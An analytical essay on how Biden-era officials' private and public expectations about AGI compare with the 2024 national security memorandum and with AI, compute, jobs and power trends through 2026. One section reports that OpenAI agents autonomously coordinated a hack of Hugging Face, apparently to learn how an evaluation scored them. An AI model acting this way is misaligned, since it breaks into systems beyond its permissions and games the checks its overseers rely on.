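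In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that AI's effect might be appearing as slower hiring rather than unemployment. Raimondo was still arguing then that AI's effects were a matter of choice. If people really thought that AI would only put everyone out of work and cause endless security problems, she said at Harvard, "we would be crazy to allow it to happen". But *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reported that in the same discussion she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would act before a "massive crisis". The federal government is best placed to change the incentives of every American employer at once. If it doesn't act, the choice falls to individual states and companies, each of which can lose business to rivals that choose differently.

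## What officials believed and what they wrote

The officials behind the 2024 statements talked more freely about AGI after they left government. Their interviews are the best public evidence of what they privately expected, but they are weaker evidence than anything written at the time, because people who have seen how events are going tend to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were.

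### Buchanan in December and in March

Buchanan made his remark about not "getting into the AGI discussion" on December 9, 2024, while he still worked for Biden. Later in the same answer, which appears in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he said that large general-purpose systems had "tremendous value to national security", "even if they're not general intelligence". He could have said this whatever he believed about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. But his answer shows that he had considered the difference between general-purpose systems and AGI, and that he preferred a case for the memorandum that didn't depend on AGI.

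On March 4, 2025, six weeks after leaving the White House, Buchanan appeared on New York Times columnist Ezra Klein's podcast, in an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". This time he did discuss AGI. Citing trend lines he had seen in the White House, he said he expected systems that would fit the term within a couple of years. He used the usual definition of AGI, which Marcus quotes and calls reasonable in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. But Buchanan doubted that any system would meet the full definition within about four years.

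The two forecasts seem to conflict, since a couple of years from March 2025 is 2027 and four years is 2029. He probably meant that by 2027 a very broad system would be better than people at some things and many would be willing to call it AGI, but that it would fall short at enough tasks to miss the strict definition for some time. So even the most bullish official who spoke publicly was not predicting AGI, as usually defined, before 2029.

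Other people's summaries of the interview left out this distinction. Klein's title presented one former adviser's expectation as something the government knew. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reported that Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade. This is closer to what he said, because AI can be transformative without being AGI.

Ben Buchanan was still optimistic about AI in late 2025, when he said in the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he saw "no signs of AI progress slowing down". He also felt events had confirmed his 2021 beliefs that AI would affect cyber operations and competition with China, and that it would keep improving as developers used more computing power. He did not list a date for AGI among those beliefs.

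### Sullivan since the speech

At a White House briefing on January 13, 2025, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest national security threat facing the next administration. Instead of China or Russia, he cited the "breathtaking speed with which AI is going to transform" the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). His wording was firmer than in October, when he had called AI "potentially transformative", but he still gave no date.

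A few days later Sullivan called two columnists. By their account in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won the race. This is the nearest he came to setting a date of his own while in office, but the wording is the columnists'. They also described AI as something "many believe will be smarter and more capable than humans", without attributing that belief to Sullivan. In direct quotations, he warned of lethal weapons in more hands, lost jobs and misinformation, all of which could happen without AGI. He added, "I personally am not an AI doomer."

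Sullivan gave his fullest answer in the summer of 2025, when the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked how "AGI-pilled" he was, meaning how convinced that AGI was coming soon. He called powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that governments had to plan for. He said he did not think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very clever people disagreed about how many obstacles remained. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans, sent it to many people and called some of them to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it totally credible and others less so.

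Sullivan also said that he had taken the possibility "very seriously" as national security adviser. This recollection is flattering, but the October speech supports it, since he gave the fast-progress view half of his account of what experts expected. In that speech he attributed the view to "some experts", but by 2025 he was vouching for it himself as a possibility.

In February 2026, Walter Isaacson interviewed Jake Sullivan on *Amanpour and Company*. Sullivan and Tal Feldman had described eight possible worlds in a *Foreign Affairs* article, and Isaacson began with the one he thought might be the most likely. In it, superintelligence is near, a country that falls behind can't easily catch up, and China is racing to get there. According to the transcript, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan replied that many people, including the heads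 of major American AI companies, would say this was the real world. He did not say whether he agreed. When discussing a related dispute over whether language models could lead to progress in robotics or developers needed a different kind of model, he said he was not "in a position to adjudicate between brilliant people" and recommended investing in both.

Sullivan's position hardly changed in more than fifteen months, although AI models improved a great deal in that time. He may have had a settled view that nobody could know. That view is also comfortable for a former official, because events are unlikely to prove it wrong.

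### Why was the memorandum so cautious?

The White House's AI adviser saw trend lines leading to something like AGI, but the drafters wrote only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." Officials may have expected AGI soon and chosen cautious words. They may have disagreed and settled on wording they could all accept. Or they may have become more confident only after October, as new models appeared.

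The chip export controls of October 2022 are a precedent for deliberate caution in official statements. The government justified them by citing China's use of American chips in its military. At CSIS, Allen observed that officials must publish the reasons that give them legal authority, but needn't publish every reason they have, and asked Buchanan whether they had also been thinking about frontier AI. Buchanan would not speak for his colleagues. He said that he had long been convinced of the importance of computing power for AI, and that the facts about China's military were "kind of all you need". He later told ChinaTalk much the same thing, saying that officials had talked about nuclear weapons and codebreaking before even considering very powerful AI.

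These officials had already justified one large AI policy with its least disputable reasons. If they wrote the memorandum the same way, they would have left AGI out whether or not they expected it.

Axios columnists wrote that Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt in private", which is some evidence that the officials were hiding a forecast of AGI. But according to the columnists, the officials were blunt about China, saying that every move was meant to keep it from getting ahead in AI and that basically nothing else mattered. The columnists are plainly fascinated by superhuman AI, and would presumably have reported a private prediction of AGI if they had heard one.

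The best evidence of disagreement comes from Teddy Collins, who worked at DeepMind for five years before joining the White House and helping to write the memorandum. In July 2025 he co-hosted an interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, and described his conversations with people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They would agree that AI would be a very big deal, and then name one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30% over the next 18 months. Collins thought they were "missing the forest for the trees", and wanted them to consider changes as deep as those electricity brought.

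People with this incremental outlook contributed to the memorandum. Sullivan opened his October speech by thanking colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and his own staff for producing it. Collins and the people he found unimaginative could both have agreed to a phrase like "may continue."

Collins, however, described a failure of imagination and mentioned no fight over the text. He complained that officials were "blind to the long tail of really transformative possibilities". A long tail usually means outcomes that are individually unlikely. So even Collins, one of the memorandum's more ambitious authors, may have wanted the agencies to take radical change into account without thinking it the most probable outcome.

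Buchanan played down any division. Allen told him that a speaker on an earlier panel had found the memorandum so different from the administration's previous AI policies that another president might have issued it. Buchanan replied that the same people had written them all and that he thought they were consistent. He was talking about policy, though, and serving officials seldom discuss their colleagues' disagreements in public.

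The possibility that officials changed their minds depends on the order of events:

- September 12, 2024: OpenAI releases a preview of its reasoning model o1.
- October 24: the White House releases the memorandum.
- December 9: Buchanan avoids the AGI discussion at CSIS.
- December 20: OpenAI announces o3, a much stronger successor to o1.
- January 20, 2025: DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1 on the day that Biden leaves office.
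- March 4: Buchanan talks about AGI on Klein's podcast.

Some officials had high expectations of AI before o3, although someone who was unsure about AGI on December 9 could easily have become surer after seeing it. Buchanan said that he had seen the trend lines in the White House, and he dated his conviction about AI to between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out how reliably models improved with scale. A month before OpenAI announced o3, Raimondo said that AI might replace the human mind. R1 can't have been a complete surprise to Sullivan, who told PBS that his team had been sending him memos about DeepSeek for well over a year before its breakthrough.

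Both the AI models and Buchanan's job changed between his two interviews, so the interviews can't show which change accounts for the difference in what he said. He spoke for the president in December and only for himself in March. An account from an official who left before o3 appeared, or who stayed in government for some months afterwards, would be better evidence, but nobody in either position has given a comparable one.

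Disagreement fits the public evidence best, mainly because Sullivan described a range of opinion at the time and has given the same account since. Caution probably explains some of the wording too, at least for Buchanan. A change of mind is the weakest of the three explanations, since it contradicts what both men have said about their years in office. But it is hard to rule out, because people often misremember when they became convinced of something.

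### Klein's challenge

Klein asked Buchanan why the government had done so little if perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Klein said that everything was voluntary and that, apart from export controls on chips, nobody could explain what needed doing.

Klein was reacting to Buchanan's remark that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming", which would arrive after its time and which the next team would have to deal with. Buchanan had used the same image at CSIS in December, while still in office, saying that "we have laid a foundation" and that many of the vital decisions were still to come. In his answer to Klein, he gave AISI as an example of an institution meant to help the next team manage the technology.

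The administration had used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents place demands on industry, to make companies hand over the results of safety tests, so Klein was not quite right that everything was voluntary. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that one chief executive estimated complying took about one employee-day a year. Buchanan meant this as a defence of the rule, but it also supports Klein's case, because that is very little to ask of a company that may be two years from building something like AGI.

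Buchanan answered Klein mainly by appealing to "intellectual humility". He said a person could look at the trend and conclude that the technology was coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Marcus welcomed this as an admission of doubt about the timing. Klein then emailed him to suggest that Buchanan had been talking more about what to do than about when AGI would come, and Marcus granted that Klein might be right. Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better. It also makes modest policies easier to reconcile with a bold forecast, since an official can be confident that AGI is coming soon and still be unsure how to respond.

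Uncertainty about the remedy is a good reason to delay measures that could do serious harm if mistaken, but not easy, harmless ones such as letting officials use the technology. Buchanan said that for essentially his whole time in the White House, AI tools were not available on government computers, even unclassified ones. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he had used them much less in office than he did afterwards. Most of the people writing the rules had little daily experience of the technology they were regulating. Klein called it "slightly damning" that the administration had not used Claude for its memos, whereas Marcus thought that was a sensible precaution because he presumed that all language models were a security risk.

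The memorandum was also useful only if later officials built on it. Buchanan had made a similar point about America's lead over China in computing power, telling ChinaTalk that it only bought time and that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". In July 2025, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said at Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) that the Trump administration was building on the work of Buchanan and his colleagues. Eleven months later, Trump replaced the memorandum, which the White House said had "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

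### Marcus on the forecast

Marcus thought there was "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years of March 2025. He listed four things that an AGI would have to do reliably and that language models still could not:

- apply abstract ideas to new cases, however different these are from the training examples
- reason with such abstractions
- keep track of individual people and things, and their properties, without making facts up
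- understand complicated sentences

He had published the same list of four problems in a book in 2001, and a quarter of a century later he still saw no principled solution to any of them. As an example, he cited a study in which a small version of o1 failed to multiply very long numbers, which a good scientific calculator does without error. He also cited GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released after more than two years of expensive work and many reviewers found disappointing. He thought researchers might solve some of the problems in two or three years, but that solving them all at once would take something like a miracle.

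The strength of this argument depends on whether the problems are separate. If each of the four had a 50% chance of being solved within three years (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of solving all of them would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If they shared one underlying cause, a single advance might solve them all, and the chance could be as high as 50%. People who expect AGI soon mostly believe something like this second case, because larger models and better training have tended to improve many abilities together. Marcus treats the problems as separate, but the length of time they have existed does not show that they are.

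The multiplication example is simpler to answer, because a model that can write and run a short program can multiply numbers of any length, as a person can with a calculator. Marcus would reply that a system which makes elementary mistakes will make them elsewhere too, and in early 2025 that fairly described the products on sale. But his argument was based on the weaknesses of particular models, and such arguments quickly go out of date. His two-to-three-year period runs until March 2028.

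Marcus also objected that the policies Klein and Buchanan discussed, such as chip controls and huge investments in infrastructure, "rest almost entirely on the assumption that AGI is nigh". Buchanan in effect replied to this in his ChinaTalk interview, saying that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". A government that wants to hinder China's nuclear weapons programme has enough reason to withhold the chips that help design those weapons.

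This answer is good on chips but weaker on electricity. At CSIS, Buchanan said that the country also needed more power for electric vehicles and new factories. Those needs would justify building a good deal of new power capacity even if AI stalled, but hardly the upper end of the "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" that Sullivan cited for AI.

### The AI Now Institute on who benefits

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, was less concerned with whether the forecast was true than with how it helped companies. In *The AGI Mythology*, it describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute argues that nobody can say exactly what AGI is or how to recognise it, yet its promised benefits are so large that they seem to outweigh any present harm. One example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data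 centres do to the climate by saying that people were not going to solve climate change by themselves anyway. Such promises help AI companies attract investment and give governments an excuse not to regulate. The institute calls the American government under both Biden and Trump the "chief enabler" of the companies' race to AGI, and cites Klein's interview with Buchanan in support.

The institute cites as a precedent the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and failed even by its own standards. It also cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is a serious point against the fast-progress view, but AI companies were also changing their methods, as o1 showed, so the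 survey does not rule out AGI by another route.

Some of the officials have since begun working with AI companies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he does some advising for Anthropic and other companies. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, had become Anthropic's head of national security by the time he spoke at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025. These ties are a reason to discount their recollections somewhat, because people who work with AI companies benefit from having been right about AI early, but they are much weaker evidence about what the officials believed in 2024. Buchanan had argued for the importance of computing power in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, before he entered the White House.

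The best reply to the institute is the administration's own record. Officials who wanted to use AGI to win favours for companies would presumably have mentioned it in the memorandum, and they didn't. The administration also used export controls to cut off much of the Chinese market for Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the industry, and kept them despite its lobbying. The institute could fairly answer that Nvidia sells chips, while American companies that build models gain when their Chinese rivals can't buy them. So the controls show that officials were willing to hurt one powerful company, but not that their sense of urgency left the industry as a whole worse off.

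Showing that someone benefits from a forecast does not show that the forecast is false.

### The records that could settle it

Documents from 2024 would be far better evidence than interviews, especially early drafts of the memorandum, the agencies' comments on them, and the papers Sullivan's staff wrote for him about AI.

| If officials... | Drafts and comments might contain | Staff papers might contain |
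|---|---|---|
| expected AGI soon and wrote cautiously | References to AGI or to dates, later deleted | Forecasts of AGI within a few years, written before October 2024 |
| disagreed with one another | Requests from agencies for weaker wording, or from White House staff for stronger | Conflicting estimates from different offices |
| changed their minds later | Little about AGI at any stage | Later dates before o3 and earlier ones after it |

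The classified annex may reveal little about officials' expectations for AGI. An official told reporters that it was mainly about threats from adversaries, and a speaker on a Lawfare podcast that week understood that a classified document accompanying the memorandum concerned export controls. Officials could have written about either subject without estimating when AGI would arrive.

Most of the White House papers will stay closed for years. The National Security Council's files count as presidential records, and under the Presidential Records Act, as it stood when Biden left office, the public can start requesting them after five years, on January 20, 2030. A departing president may restrict some categories for up to twelve years, in this case until January 20, 2037. Those categories include classified material and confidential advice from aides, which would cover many of the papers relevant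 to this section. Papers that are still properly classified can stay secret after that, and a document from 2024 would normally be declassified automatically at the end of 2049.

Researchers can already use the Freedom of Information Act to request the Defense and Commerce departments' copies of drafts and comments. The departments may withhold classified passages and internal advice less than 25 years old. Such advice typically includes an agency's comments on a draft, so a request made now would probably produce a heavily redacted file.

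## How the 2024 wording compares with events through 2026

The officials' private forecasts may stay hidden for years, but readers can now compare their published statements with two years of events. The memorandum's firmest claim about the future was that the drivers of AI progress showed "little sign of abating".

### Did the drivers abate?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data centres behind AI, estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 they grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the slowdown came before Biden signed the memorandum. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. At 2.5-fold a year,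 companies in late 2026 were adding about six times as much computing power each quarter as two years earlier.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has figures for two other drivers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much of this work. None of these figures measures training data, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that developers were running out of it.

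Investment may be the next driver to weaken. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can borrow only so much to cover the difference.

It is too early to check Caleb Withers's forecast that by 2030 developers would train models with at least 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, but it looks more plausible than it did. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the computation used in training runs grew at that rate from GPT-4's release to the end of 2030, it would double about 13.3 times, an increase of almost exactly 10,000-fold. It may well grow more slowly, because companies also need their largest sites to serve customers.

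The 2024 claim about the drivers has held up, at least for computing power, hardware and investment. A fall in investment in 2025 would have counted against it.

### Did capabilities plateau?

Mathematics papers suggest that AI capabilities did not level off. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians using existing models more, or becoming more willing to disclose it. But in autumn 2024 no public model could be trusted to do a day's skilled work, and by 2026 some were contributing to original research.

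Image generators improved too. According to Epoch AI, American adults recognise pictures from early Midjourney models as AI-made about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Part of that improvement probably came before Sullivan spoke, since the comparison starts with much older models.

The experts who told Sullivan that AI had levelled off or soon would were wrong about these two years. The view he reported was about AI as a whole, so it was wrong even if simply making models bigger did bring diminishing returns, as Marcus argued, and much of the progress came from training models to reason step by step.

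The 2024 statements were more accurate about the "last-mile work" of putting AI to use. In June 2026, more than nineteen months after Sullivan urged officers to adopt the best systems quickly, Trump was still ordering agencies to close "the capability gap" between the public's AI and their own, in the memorandum that replaced Biden's. That accuracy does not show that the statements correctly predicted what models would be able to do by 2026.

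Events have also been consistent with the memorandum's cautious forecast that shared, general-purpose models might replace specialised tools. In biology, where Sullivan had cited a specialised protein system as his example of rapid progress, 17% of preprints now acknowledge using a large language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools, according to Epoch AI. However, biologists' use of these models may not reflect their use in intelligence agencies, and many biologists may be using them only to edit their prose.

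### Has AGI arrived?

Whether AGI has arrived still depends on the definition. If it means a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do, the leading models of December 2026 are close enough that people can argue about whether they qualify. Some mathematicians credit AI with a substantial part in their research. But the definition requires ability in nearly all fields, and success in mathematics doesn't show that.

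No model meets the congressional commission's 2024 definition of AGI, which required surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. RAND's definition, based on the ability to do most economically valuable work, is harder to apply. Employers have not replaced most of their workers, but that would also be true if the models were good enough and adoption was slow.

AGI has probably not arrived yet, though this is much less certain than it was in 2024. Sullivan's account of the fast-progress view gave the date as "well within this decade", which leaves until about 2029, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

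### The dangerous abilities in the testing orders

Of the dangerous abilities that the memorandum told AISI to test for, skill at cyberattacks has the clearest public evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days in July 2026.

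The agents acted autonomously but may not have been malicious, since their main aim seems to have been to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. A sentence in section 1(c) of Biden's White House memorandum fits the case better: "Harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent" if systems lack sufficient protections. Because the claim is only that harm could occur, one incident is enough to prove it, and no number of years without one could have disproved it.

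Such abilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight (freely downloadable) model for cyber tasks, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If government testers found a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, they might have about half a year before the same ability was freely available. Section 3.1(a) had warned that competitors "may soon devote resources" to AI that American developers could not match without government support. By Epoch AI's estimate, the competitors were close behind but had not caught up.

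AI has become more capable without yet causing more harm that the public can notice. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short period, and a poll of adults would probably miss a single serious attack on a power company or an army, which is the kind of attack the drafters had in mind.

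AI systems also do some of the work of building AI. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. That figure measures usage, and it doesn't show how much the agents contribute or whether a model could build a dangerous successor without help. The memorandum called for classified tests for chemical and biological weapons, so the public can't see whatever officials have learned.

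### Was the power built?

Sullivan cited "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power in a warning rather than a forecast, but comparing his figures with later events can still show how realistic they were.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI put AI's worldwide demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. The United States accounts for only part of that demand, so American AI had at most reached the bottom of Sullivan's range, and "hundreds" of gigawatts would be several times what AI was using worldwide.

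Individual sites were also smaller than the industry had hoped. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of the computing equipment at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest operating AI data centre, at 946 megawatts. That is less than a fifth of the 5 gigawatts that OpenAI had proposed for a single site two years earlier. If the record for power grew as fast as the record for computing capacity, a site would reach 5 gigawatts in about February 2028. It will probably take longer, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

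These figures measure demand, but Sullivan was asking for clean supply. Solar developers were already adding tens of gigawatts a year to the American grid when he spoke, which on a generous reading meets his request. But they were building for every kind of customer, and a solar farm delivers its full output for only part of the day. If he meant tens of gigawatts of steady clean power for AI, nobody had built that by the end of 2026. His "next few years" were not over by then, and the United States had not lost its lead, so his warning remained largely untested.

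### Did AI replace workers?

Raimondo gave no date for AI's "potential to replace the human mind", and AI's effects so far fall far short of that. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

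The 19% is how far young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell relative to their employment in other occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists explain that young people's employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below 1. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the other occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

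The economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before most people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the most obvious rival explanation, that higher rates caused it. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

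A November 2026 report on white-collar work gives a larger number. According to Irwin and Brown, its researchers extended the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 and found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend implied. Most of the shortfall is jobs that were never created, but white-collar employment had also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of the shortfall. Its size also depends on the choice of trend, and nobody knows how many white-collar workers employers would have wanted in 2026 without AI.

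RAISE US, the nonprofit Raimondo co-founded, published this report with the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. RAISE US's fundraising is a reason to examine the 1.5 million figure carefully, but not to dismiss the finding behind it, because the Stanford economists also found that hiring had slowed.

Slower hiring of young people might be the start of what Raimondo called "the transition that is coming", or it could equally be an ordinary adjustment of the kind she thought AI would prevent. A decline concentrated among beginners, while experienced workers keep their jobs, isn't yet evidence that AI has broken the old pattern in which displaced workers eventually find other work.

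### How much credit does a hedge earn?

Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, named after an American meteorologist. It is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose that in October 2024 four officials had said how likely AI was to progress rapidly over the next two years:

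| Official's answer | Score after rapid progress | Score after a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| "90%" | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| "10%" | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| "50%" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "We must be ready for either" | None | None |

The official who said 90% deserves credit now because that answer would have scored badly if progress had plateaued. The one who said 50% gets the same mediocre score whatever happens. Sullivan, who wanted the government ready for "every scenario along the spectrum", gave the fourth answer, which can't be graded. The "may" in section 1(e) of the memorandum can't be graded either. The statement about the drivers is closer to the first answer but gives no number.

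Hindsight makes the hedged wording look more perceptive than it was. Someone who reads in December 2026 that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" will naturally think of what models have learned to do since and credit the wording with foresight. If models had stalled in early 2025, the same reader would have admired its caution, because "may" allowed for either outcome.

Rapid progress is strong evidence against the plateau view but only weak evidence of what officials expected. It is some evidence because well-informed people tend to hold more accurate beliefs, and the White House could ask companies for information that the public never saw. But some of the experts who advised Sullivan had at least as much inside knowledge, and he said the experts disagreed.

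A call for preparation is better judged by whether the preparations were worth their cost and worked when the government needed them than by its accuracy as a forecast alone. There is little public evidence about testing. The independent account of the Hugging Face break-in came from METR, after two of its staff and a contractor had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Government testers may have done much more that isn't public.

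### What became of the documents

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. Soon afterwards he told officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". The centre remained responsible for arranging voluntary tests with developers.

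The memorandum lasted longer, until Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026. Before the inauguration, LawAI, a legal research group, had pointed out that he could rescind it on his first day, but that presidents tend to keep much of their predecessors' national security policy. Section 3(f) of the new White House memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework of rules for agencies. Biden's last deadline for a one-time task had passed seven weeks before the replacement, so Trump mainly ended standing duties, such as the annual reports that would have run to 2030.

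Government testing of AI continued after the 2024 document was no longer in force. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (Fudan University, 2026) describes a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, which Trump set up three days before he signed the new memorandum. Klare reads the two directives as a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first placed few limits on AI companies. The new memorandum orders the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies to produce, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI in national security work. It gives no orders to the Commerce Department, which Biden had put in charge of unclassified testing.

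The Trump administration was also less guarded about the technology. It wrote that AI "will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history, while the Biden administration had written only that AI "could transform" the national security mission. But the Trump administration had seen another nineteen months of progress, and it didn't give a date either.
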